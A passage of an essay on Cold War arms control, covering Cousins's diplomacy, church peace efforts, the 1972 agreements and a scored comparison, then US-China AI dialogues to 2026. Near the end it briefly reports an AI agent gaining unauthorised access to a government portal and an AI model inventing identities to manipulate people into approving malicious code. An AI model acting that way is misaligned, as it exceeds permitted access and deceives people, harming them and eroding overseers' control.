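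Arthur Dean, whom Khrushchev also named as a source of the low figure, denied having given it. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, described his talks the previous autumn with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov. Kuznetsov reminded Dean that Dean had once spoken of a "small" number of inspections, so Dean decided to explain what he meant by small. Even by the Soviet scientists' count of 60 unidentified tremors a year, inspecting a fifth would mean twelve inspections, and better instruments might reduce this only to eight or ten.

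In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) corrected a similar mistake about the automatic stations. Khrushchev believed Washington had accepted them because American scientists had endorsed them at the Pugwash conference in London. Kennedy replied that the scientists had spoken as individuals and that none of them was a seismologist. Soviet delegates to such conferences had instructions from their government, so Khrushchev could easily assume that American delegates did too. The informality that made private talks useful to Americans could therefore mislead the Soviet leadership.

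### Whether Cousins broke the deadlock

Five days after the December meeting, Khrushchev sent Kennedy an offer of inspections, which Wittner treats as a result of the conversation. But Dean's telegram shows that in early November, a month before Cousins arrived, Kuznetsov had read him a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same numbers. Cousins may have encouraged Khrushchev to make the offer directly to Kennedy, but the offer did not result from their conversation.

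Kennedy asked for more inspections, and by spring Khrushchev was angry. Wittner says Kennedy saw Cousins for 80 minutes on 12 March and telephoned him the day before Cousins returned to the Soviet Union. Cousins met Khrushchev at Khrushchev's Black Sea retreat in April. He also asked, on the Pope's behalf, for the release of Josef Beran, the archbishop of Prague.

The two men argued about inspections for hours. Khrushchev said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, even though his advisers thought the Americans only wanted to spy. He said the Americans had then asked for more. In the 1986 interview, Cousins recalled packing his briefcase and saying he would have to confess his failure to the president, and to his wife and daughters. Khrushchev told him to sit down. He finally accepted that there had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was Kennedy's.

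Nobody else has described the scene with the briefcase. Other records suggest that Kennedy's advisers expected less of the trip than Cousins did. The National Security Archive's *Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk, National Security Advisor, McGeorge Bundy* partly transcribes and partly summarises a White House recording of 5 April, in which Rusk says he told Cousins to go strictly as a private citizen. The Kennedys guessed that Khrushchev had agreed to see Cousins because he thought Cousins was close to them. The group spent much of the meeting discussing whether to send Rusk or Robert Kennedy to Moscow, and whether a tour of universities would make a convincing cover.

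| Period | What Cousins did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | Saw Kennedy before his trip | Kuznetsov told Dean that Moscow would accept at most two or three inspections |
| December 1962 | Saw Khrushchev in Moscow | Khrushchev made the same offer by letter, and Kennedy answered that the American figure was eight to ten |
| April 1963 | Saw Khrushchev on the Black Sea, then proposed a major speech on peace to Kennedy | Ambassadors prepared to deliver a joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan proposing talks between senior representatives |
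| June 1963 | Submitted a 16-page draft for the speech | Kennedy gave the speech and announced the Moscow talks |
| July 1963 | No part in the talks | Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and the negotiators agreed on a partial ban |

The joint letter of April is the main evidence against the claim that Cousins rescued the talks. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* of 15 April, Washington told its ambassador to assure Khrushchev that it had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections. Official diplomats were giving Khrushchev the same reassurance as Cousins in the same weeks, and they also proposed the high-level talks that produced the treaty. The quarrel that Cousins had gone to settle ended only because the partial ban needed no inspections.

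Cousins has a better claim to have influenced the speech at American University. According to American University, he proposed the speech on 30 April, and the language he contributed came from a draft of 1 June. Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, wrote that the State Department would never have suggested such a speech on its own. Burr and Montford credit the speech and the leaders' secret correspondence with breaking the ice.

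The historian Allen Pietrobon has made the fullest case for Cousins's influence. Pietrobon (2016) used White House recordings and newly found documents, and concluded that Cousins played "only a small part in the larger effort" but intervened at a pivotal moment. He argues that Cousins calmed Khrushchev and gave Kennedy fresh ideas. He went further in a 2022 biography, claiming that Cousins had "an enormous impact", according to Wittner (2025) in *Book Review*. Robey (2024), in *Citizen Diplomat, Global Activist*, writes that powerful people on both sides respected Cousins despite his criticism of Cold War politics.

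The earlier, smaller claim fits the evidence better. Cousins helped to stop a quarrel from getting worse and gave Kennedy a good idea when he was looking for one. Kennedy and Khrushchev both already wanted some kind of treaty. Zhukov had told Cousins bluntly that Khrushchev needed "some results for his policy" of seeking agreement with the West, or Soviet policy would have to change.

Cousins thought that fear had brought Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Pope together. In an article on Slipyj's release, he wrote that they were united by "the vulnerability of civilization to modern destructive power". He reported that Khrushchev had told him privately about his nightmares over how close the crisis had come to war. Khrushchev knew that Cousins would repeat this to Kennedy, so his remark was also a message to the president.

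### The Pope's argument for restraint

John XXIII issued the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth") on 11 April 1963, the same week Cousins met Khrushchev. Popes normally address encyclicals to Catholics, but he addressed this one to all people of good will as well. He argued mostly from human reason and dignity, which non-believers could also accept.

He wrote that justice and reason required governments to stop the arms race, reduce their stockpiles together, ban nuclear weapons and control disarmament effectively. He granted that fear of modern weapons deterred war, but warned that an unforeseen incident might still start one, and that continued testing might endanger life on Earth. He did not want peace to depend permanently on equal armaments, and thought it could last only if nations trusted one another. In Rawls's terms, he wanted the modus vivendi between the superpowers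 to become an overlapping consensus.

He also gave Catholics a reason to deal with communists. He did not withdraw the Church's condemnation of communism as false, but he distinguished an error from the person who holds it, and a false philosophy from the political movements that grow out of it. Movements change with circumstances and may contain good elements, so Catholics could sometimes work with them for practical ends. Khrushchev had reached a similar position when he told Cousins that neither he nor the Pope would convert the other.

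The Soviet press welcomed the encyclical. Kennedy, the first Catholic president, said that he was proud of it as a Catholic and had learned from it as an American. The encyclical probably made his policy easier to defend to Catholics, many of whom were strongly anti-communist. It probably did not change the policy, since Kennedy and Macmillan were already preparing their joint letter. Conservative critics in Italy thought the Pope had been naive, and they blamed his audience with Khrushchev's son-in-law when the Italian Communist Party gained about a million votes in the election that April.

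### How far Moscow steered its churches

The Russian Orthodox Church joined the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, at its assembly in New Delhi in November 1961. In 1948 a church conference in Moscow had refused to take part in the Council and condemned it as a political instrument of the West. The Church could not have changed its position without the government's permission, because a state council supervised its appointments, finances and foreign travel.

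The government gave its permission during an anti-religious campaign. Between 1958 and 1964 Khrushchev's officials closed about half of the country's Orthodox parishes. Soviet bishops went abroad to speak for peace and to deny that the state persecuted believers. Aleksandr Karev, the Baptist leader at the first Dartmouth conference, was in a similar position. In 1960 state pressure led his Baptist union to instruct its ministers to restrain evangelism and keep children away from services, and many congregations broke away in protest.

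Metropolitan Nikodim, who ran the Orthodox Church's foreign relations from 1960, spoke up for Soviet policy, but he also had his own reasons for seeking contacts abroad, since a church with foreign friends was harder to close down quietly. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Gleb Yakunin, a priest who had become a member of the Russian parliament, examined KGB files that listed senior churchmen as agents under code names and described the tasks they carried out at the World Council's meetings. The files are good evidence of KGB control, but KGB officers had an interest in exaggerating what their agents achieved. The files also don't show what a bishop believed, since any bishop who travelled had to report to the authorities.

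The Christian Peace Conference is a clearer test. The Czech Protestant theologian Josef Hromádka and others founded it in Prague in 1958 to bring together churches from East and West against nuclear war. Hromádka sincerely believed that Christians could live with socialism, and he had accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. When Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, he protested to the Soviet ambassador. The following year, members loyal to Moscow forced out the general secretary, and Hromádka resigned as president. Many Western members left, and Nikodim later became president. The organisation accepted sincere Christians only as long as their views suited the Soviet government.

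### Western clergy and the charge of being used

Critics accused Western clergy of lending their good name to this system. The charge is strongest when the clergy kept quiet about persecution to preserve the contact. In 1975 Yakunin and a lay colleague, Lev Regelson, wrote to the World Council's assembly in Nairobi, asking it to help persecuted believers. The assembly's newspaper printed the letter, and delegates proposed a resolution that named the Soviet Union. After Soviet delegates objected, the assembly adopted a vaguer text asking for an inquiry into religious liberty in all countries that had signed a recent European security agreement. A Soviet court sent Yakunin to a labour camp in 1980.

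Billy Graham, the best-known American evangelist, faced the same criticism in May 1982. Against the advice of American diplomats, he went to Moscow for a conference of religious leaders against nuclear catastrophe, which the Russian Orthodox Church had organised with the state's approval. Once a fierce anti-communist, he had come to believe that the arms race threatened God's creation and that Christians had a duty to warn against it. He privately asked the Soviet authorities to respect believers, but he told reporters that he had seen no persecution during his visit, which delighted his hosts and angered dissidents and many American Christians.

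The Soviet government gained a famous guest at a conference that supported its propaganda. Graham gained access, and in 1984 he returned to preach in four Soviet cities, so it is too simple to say that the hosts used him. There is little sign that the visit affected arms policy in Moscow or Washington.

The American Catholic bishops were harder to dismiss as Soviet tools. They drafted their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* in public and approved it on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. They reasoned from the Christian theory of just war, which forbids attacks on civilians and requires that a war do more good than harm. They concluded that bombing cities was wrong, even in retaliation, and that they could imagine no case in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. They doubted that anyone could keep such a war limited.

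The American bishops found deterrence harder to judge, because it rests on a threat they thought it would be wrong to carry out. Pope John Paul II had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The bishops accepted it on that condition, opposed weapons designed for winning a nuclear war, and called for verifiable agreements to halt new nuclear weapons. In November 1983, French bishops reasoning from the same tradition defended their country's smaller force as protection against blackmail.

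Reagan's officials took the drafts seriously enough to lobby against them. William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote to the bishops that the United States did not target Soviet civilians as such, and the bishops quoted this in the final letter. Clark was describing existing policy, so the bishops obtained a public statement of it, not a change. In April 1982, before the bishops circulated their first draft, Reagan had already declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. Their letter may have made it harder for his administration to talk about prevailing in a nuclear war, but so did the much larger protest movement the bishops had joined.

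## Comparing the agreements that held with those that failed

In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a partial test ban but not on a comprehensive one, although they feared nuclear war equally during both sets of talks. Fear of war was evidently not enough, and comparing agreements that held with those that failed should show what else the superpowers needed. McDonnell attempted this comparison in his study for CNA, using three cases. Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 failed, while the bargain over NATO's nuclear weapons succeeded and opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The third case, the test moratorium, held for almost three years and then collapsed.

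For every case, he asked whether the agreement succeeded and six questions about possible causes. Did American officials think cheating would be easy to hide? Would the deal favour one side? Were officials looking years or decades ahead? Did both sides see a common threat? Did the American agencies support the deal? Did more than two states have to agree? The answers led him to his three factors: relative advantage, time horizons and whether cheating is hard to conceal.

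### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, so that neither could secretly prepare a surprise attack. The day before, he had asked Marshal Zhukov whether the Soviet Union could accept inspection of large sites such as airfields and missile factories. Zhukov said it could, but Eisenhower had not mentioned aircraft. After the session on the 21st, Khrushchev rejected the plan and Zhukov sided with him.

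The Americans would have learned far more from the plan than the Soviets would have. Moscow already knew where most American bases were, while Washington knew little about the Soviet interior. Eisenhower had made the same point to the British the day before, and the photographs would have helped the Americans choose nuclear targets. A refused flight would have been obvious at once, so cheating was not the difficulty. Eisenhower also expected to look good if Moscow refused, though McDonnell thinks he would have honoured the plan if Moscow had accepted.

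The Soviet Union's refusal of Open Skies protected its secrets for less than a year. American U-2 aircraft began photographing the country without permission in July 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. The two sides and their allies signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### The bargain over NATO's weapons

From the mid-1950s the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, under American custody, for allied forces to use in a war. It then proposed the multilateral force, a shared NATO missile fleet. Soviet leaders would not sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while that plan remained under consideration, and the talks made little progress until China's first nuclear test in October 1964 made both governments more anxious. According to Cameron, the two governments compromised in the second half of 1966,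 after signs that India was moving towards a bomb.

Under the compromise, the United States quietly dropped the fleet and the Soviet Union stopped asking for an explicit ban on the existing arrangements. West Germany got a seat in a new Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discussed nuclear plans but controlled no weapons. In May 1966 the head of the American disarmament agency had suggested a formula that "neither expressly permits nor prohibits" a NATO force. The text the superpowers agreed on that November became Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost word for word.

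Lawrence Weiler, one of the American negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, told Kimball and Atlas (2017), in *Lawrence Weiler*, that an American and a Russian once took a sailboat out on Lake Geneva, solved a problem over a picnic, and each reported the solution home as the other's proposal. He also said that Moscow would not discuss limits on long-range weapons until it was sure about Germany's nuclear future. The two governments announced talks on those limits on 1 July 1968, the day they signed the treaty.

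The bargain left each side with what it already had. Neither could have cheated in secret, because a NATO missile fleet would have been hard to hide. The rivalry had not eased. During these years Johnson sent half a million soldiers to fight communists in Vietnam, and more than 36,000 Americans died there. But in December 1963 he told his National Security Council that the greatest requirement was "to ensure the survival of civilization in the nuclear age". He said this in private, two weeks into his presidency, so it is good evidence of a survival motive.

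### What three cases can show

McDonnell's answers fit his conclusion less well than he suggests. The moratorium counts as two episodes, its start and its collapse, so his cases give four outcomes, and only the long view matches all four. Open Skies failed even though cheating would have been easy to spot. McDonnell gives two answers about relative advantage at the start of the moratorium. He writes in one passage that American experts had no consensus about whom it would favour, and in another that it favoured the United States. If the second answer is right, the moratorium began despite an imbalance.

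One match out of six could easily be luck. If a coin toss decided whether each possible cause was present in each case, the chance that at least one of the six would fit all four outcomes would be about 32% (1 − (15/16)^6).

The long view may also be more a result of success than a cause of it. In one case, officials turned to scoring points because they had already given up on a treaty. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, told a White House meeting that the Americans had at first wanted an agreement but had since decided that the Russians would never accept proper inspection, and "therefore" propaganda now came first.

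McDonnell records no common threat in either failure because each side saw the other as its main adversary. But adversaries can share a danger, and he later says that the threat of nuclear war existed in both cases, though leaders did not invoke it. The bigger gap is that all three of his cases date from before 1967, and none is a treaty that a government signed and then secretly broke.

### Three agreements from the spring of 1972

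The Soviet Union signed three agreements with the United States between 10 April and 26 May 1972. The Soviet leaders, their doctrine and the rivalry were the same for all three, but the agreements differed in how easily the other side could detect a breach.

#### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. Crews also aimed guns at each other, and pilots flew mock attacks that a nervous captain could mistake for real ones. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 25 May 1972 forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and requires ships that shadow others to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. It also provides for standard signals, warnings of dangerous exercises and a yearly meeting of officers. The Soviet negotiators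 wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused.

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the victim of a breach sees it immediately and can photograph it, and a captain who breaks the rules puts his own ship at risk. The agreement limited neither side's fleet, so neither gave up much by keeping it. The two navies continued their yearly meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage, but neither government left the agreement.

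#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, partly because nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent and germs were unreliable in battle. The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

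The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Together with military institutes, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and prepared to make weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them for years. The West learned the scale of the programme only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

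Satellite images could not distinguish a weapons plant from a vaccine factory, so the Soviet Union could violate the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention for almost two decades without consequences. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of the Soviet programme, wrote after emigrating that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A prisoners' dilemma without detection should turn out this way, with each side suspecting the other and neither able to prove its innocence. Few leaders in 1972 thought germ weapons could destroy their countries, so they also had less reason to keep the agreement.

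#### Missile defences

The ABM Treaty of 26 May 1972 had supporters with incompatible aims, as the historian John Maurer describes in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics would eventually produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. But the Senate split 50–50 over the first American sites in August 1969, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then backed strict limits, to hold the Soviet Union to the number of sites that Congress would pay for. When Congress seemed willing to pay for more, they demanded four American sites for each Soviet one, but they finally had to accept equal numbers.

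They did secure the right to continue research. Their allies also insisted on a clause that let a party leave if its "supreme interests" were threatened, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. The State Department and the disarmament agency saw the treaty as a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while the Pentagon saw it as a pause. This complicates McDonnell's finding about time horizons, because the officials who looked furthest ahead were planning how to leave the treaty.

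The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, since a large radar deep inland could help to guide a missile defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large inland radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a conservative attack on arms control, accused the Reagan administration of a strange silence about the radar. The treaty's American supporters also agreed that the radar was a breach. According to a letter published in the Los Angeles Times under the title *Radar Violation*, McNamara, Bundy and George Kennan said so in print in 1984, before the administration published its own accusation.

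A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, rejected the charge and pointed to a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland. At a review of the treaty in August 1988, the United States, in a statement reproduced by FAS (1988), called the Soviet radar a significant violation of a central element of the treaty. It also said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until Moscow levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Gorbachev stopped construction that October and promised in September 1989 to demolish the station without conditions. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then admitted an "open violation", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being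 Dismantled* (1990).

Moscow took nearly seven years to correct the breach. In the meantime, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, the radar helped Reagan's officials argue for their own missile defence. Still, the Americans discovered the breach before the station was working, and they could withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted, whereas they had neither advantage against Biopreparat.

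The ABM Treaty ended later and for a different reason. By the late 1990s American interceptors had improved, and officials worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea. President Bill Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States wanted missile defenses that the treaty banned and no longer feared that Russia could win a race to build them; no one had cheated this time. The treaty lapsed in June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range warheads. Weiler thought the American withdrawal had done very serious damage to relations with Russia.

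### Dominance and competition

Cameron is one of two historians who doubt that the superpowers' main purpose was to make nuclear war less likely by adjusting weapons. He thinks they wanted to keep control of a world they were losing their hold on. West Germany might get the bomb and reopen the question of Europe's division, poorer countries might use nuclear weapons to resist pressure from Washington and Moscow, and by the late 1960s allies and citizens on both sides were tired of paying for the Cold War. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 limits on missiles each addressed one or more of these problems. Cameron borrows a phrase from the theorist Hedley Bull to say that the agreements preserved "the existing distribution of power".

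This explains why the United States kept improving its weapons while it signed treaties. It had to convince its allies that it would still fight for them, or they would want their own nuclear weapons. Nixon privately doubted that it would, saying shortly before he signed the 1972 agreements that "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn." He presented better missiles, each with several warheads, as proof of commitment. Schelling thought these same innovations made a first strike more tempting.

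Cameron's account is most convincing about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the superpowers restrained their own allies as well as other countries. In 1965, a committee that President Johnson had appointed worried that American influence in Asia and the Middle East would shrink as countries there acquired nuclear weapons. The account fits the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement much less well, since neither restrained third countries.

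Cameron also concludes that the agreements prevented war mainly as parts of a political settlement. Weiler, who had no stake in Cameron's theory, supports this by saying that Moscow put Germany's future before missile talks. None of the five conditions covers this. Rivals may need to settle, or at least shelve, the dispute they might use the weapons to fight over. They don't need to settle every dispute, since talks took place during the Vietnam War.

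In *Competitive arms control* (2022), Maurer argues that a central purpose of the 1969–72 talks, which others see as cooperative, was to steer nuclear competition towards areas of American advantage. His account explains why the Pentagon accepted the ABM Treaty and why the treaty's supporters had dwindled by 2001, but it may make the outcome look more deliberate than it was. Laird and Packard lost the argument for extra sites, and they could not have known that the treaty would last until American technology matured or that the Soviet Union would be gone by then.

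### The agreements scored

A "yes" in the table means the condition held when the governments made or considered the agreement. The table also includes notes on important later changes.

| Agreement | Outcome | Shared peril | Balanced effect | Detectable cheating | Few necessary parties | Leaders able to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
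| Test ban, 1963 | Held | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear-sharing bargain, 1966 | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Held until 2002, with one major Soviet breach | Yes | Yes, but not by the late 1990s | Yes | Yes, but not by the late 1990s | Doubtful |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ended in 2019 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, but not by the 2010s | Yes |
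| Reagan–Gorbachev statement, 1985 | Both sides repeated it, but it restrained little | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Collapsed in 1961 | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1958–63 | No agreement | Yes | No | No | Doubtful | No |
| Open Skies, 1955 | Moscow refused | Doubtful | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Moscow secretly broke it | No | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |

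The test ban's effect on the balance is uncertain because the two governments estimated it differently. Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* reports that Moscow had earlier feared the West would be better at testing underground.

The nuclear-sharing bargain needed only two governments to agree, but it was worth little unless West Germany and others then renounced nuclear weapons. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, but none that could reach America, and in return it removed the threat of American missiles that could hit its territory from West Germany in minutes. By the 2010s China, which had never joined, had a large force of the missiles that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia.

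*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a book on Paul Nitze, casts doubt on leaders' ability to commit to the ABM Treaty. In its account, Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 election and cared little about its details. The Senate approved the treaty easily, but some of the men who had shaped it already saw it as temporary.

Four of the moratorium's five scores are doubtful. McDonnell's two answers leave the balance unclear. Everyone could detect a test in the air, but confidence about detecting small underground tests faded within months. France began testing while the others were observing the moratorium, and Moscow saw the French programme as a Western asset. Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted to look beyond the next test series, but weapons makers in the United States and the Soviet Union were pressing to resume testing.

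For the comprehensive ban, the doubt concerns China and France. The superpowers could tolerate other countries' tests while they kept testing underground, but stopping altogether while others continued would have been harder. The Joint Chiefs' opposition also made Senate approval unlikely.

Two of the scores for Open Skies are uncertain, because in 1955 Soviet leaders contradicted each other about what a nuclear war would do, and Khrushchev still shared power with men who might have used a concession against him. It is also unclear whether Brezhnev signed the Biological Weapons Convention intending to cheat or later gave way to scientists and officers who wanted new weapons.

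Shared peril was present for failures, such as the comprehensive test ban and the moratorium, as well as for successes such as the hotline. Only the biological convention clearly lacked it. Shared peril seems to have led the rivals to negotiate, but whether an agreement held depended mostly on how balanced it was and how easily violations could be detected. Every agreement that held was at least tolerably balanced and easy to check, and the clear failures lacked one or both. The number of parties mattered late, when China and smaller missile powers upset bargains that two states had made. Leaders' commitment is the hardest condition to judge, since it is tempting to infer it from whether the agreement held.

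Hindsight could bias any of these scores. The most reliable ones are based on records from before the outcome, such as Eisenhower's remark at breakfast and the Pentagon's insistence on a way out. Governments also seldom pursue proposals that they expect the other side to reject, which is partly why the agreements that held tended to require little.

### Whether opposed values decided the outcome

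NIPP (2025), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States and its rivals have opposed objectives because they have opposed worldviews. In its view, the United States wants stability because it is satisfied with the existing order, while its rivals want to overturn that order, and this makes "meaningful arms control impossible".

The Soviet leadership's communist worldview cannot explain why some of the agreements signed in 1972 held better than others. The same leadership kept the Incidents at Sea Agreement and most of the ABM Treaty, but broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a vast scale. The ABM Treaty also survived nineteen years of rivalry between communist and capitalist governments, and an American president withdrew from it a decade after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

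NIPP could answer that these agreements were not meaningful because they did not end the arms race, and it would be partly right. The deepest cuts, in the INF Treaty and START, came only when Gorbachev was loosening Soviet doctrine and letting in inspectors. Values also affected the other conditions. Soviet secrecy came from the political system, and it made the Open Skies flights one-sided and inspections intolerable. China's refusal of the test ban had too many causes to settle the matter. But there is no good evidence, in any of the agreements between the superpowers, that either side refused terms it would otherwise have accepted because it thought the other's values were wrong. Opposed values limited how much the rivals could agree on, mostly by making the agreements harder to balance and to check.

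## What the United States and China have agreed about AI

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, and none of their agreements about it is legally binding. Since 2023 they have endorsed an international declaration on AI risk, made one parallel promise about nuclear weapons, and announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. American officials have also described agreements that neither government has put in writing.

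### Three steps under Biden

At a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. Both rivals thus acknowledged loss of control as a real danger, but they accepted no limit on what anyone may build. China did not join the group of governments that agreed at the same summit to help test new models. At a follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused.

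President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in California later in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their delegations met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had several weeks to work on a technical question, how to detect nuclear tests, and they produced an agreed report. The AI delegations were mostly diplomats and security officials, and they had one day and no comparable question.

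Biden and Xi went further in the third step, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their own published accounts. The commitment required little change from either country, since the United States had already adopted it as policy and China had shown no sign of planning otherwise. But the two leaders agreed on it even though China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

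The nearest Cold War counterpart is the Reagan–Gorbachev statement, which also named a danger and required no immediate action. Reagan and Gorbachev, however, issued a single text and repeated it while their governments negotiated deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. Biden and Xi issued parallel summaries, and Biden had two months left in office. Their promise also doesn't cover AI errors in the information leaders rely on. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had mistakenly reported incoming missiles would not have broken the promise.

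### Two texts from Washington

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet alongside it.

| Point | White House | China |
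|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Is the dialogue set up? | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

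The texts are close enough that officials must have negotiated most of the wording together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government did not use the term in its list. The difference matters little as long as Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. If a later administration took the term literally, the American text would cover only systems far more capable than people, while the Chinese text would cover any AI. The English and Russian versions of the 1985 sentence differed in a similar way, and both governments accepted the difference.

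Both texts refer to a "next" exchange because the first had just taken place. The Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides held it during the eighth round of their trade talks, shortly before the summit, and that follow-up work would continue within those talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the incident channel. AI risk has therefore become a subject for trade negotiators, whereas scientists and military officers did much of the detailed work on Cold War arms control.

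### How far the dialogue and the channel have got

On 10 November or shortly before, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American association, that the two countries had begun the work by setting up the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that they "are establishing" a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. A week later the talks were still to come. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

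Neither government appears to have announced since then that the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month in Shenzhen, and either government could count this as the exchange, but it was a conversation between leaders, not a working meeting of officials. Trade negotiators may also have met without publicity. The dialogue therefore appears to have had only one confirmed session, in September.

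The AI channel is not necessarily late. The hotline took 11 weeks from Soviet acceptance to signature, and by 5 December 2026 ten weeks had passed since the White House announced the channel. But the hotline's negotiators settled its technical details in those 11 weeks, and nobody has published any details of the AI channel.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 is a better comparison for the new channel than the mythical Cold War "red telephone" that commentators have cited. The agreement defined the nuclear incidents that each superpower had to report. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which AI incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

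Recent incidents involving two American companies suggest why this is hard. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions both as reasons for public alarm. It is not obvious that Washington should have warned Beijing about either, since neither threatened China. In 1971 a government that lost control of a nuclear weapon would have heard about it from its own officers, but a company would usually be the first to notice that an AI system had escaped its controls, and it might have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

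According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This has a clear Cold War parallel in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, but the Chinese text does not connect it to AI.

### What happened in Shenzhen

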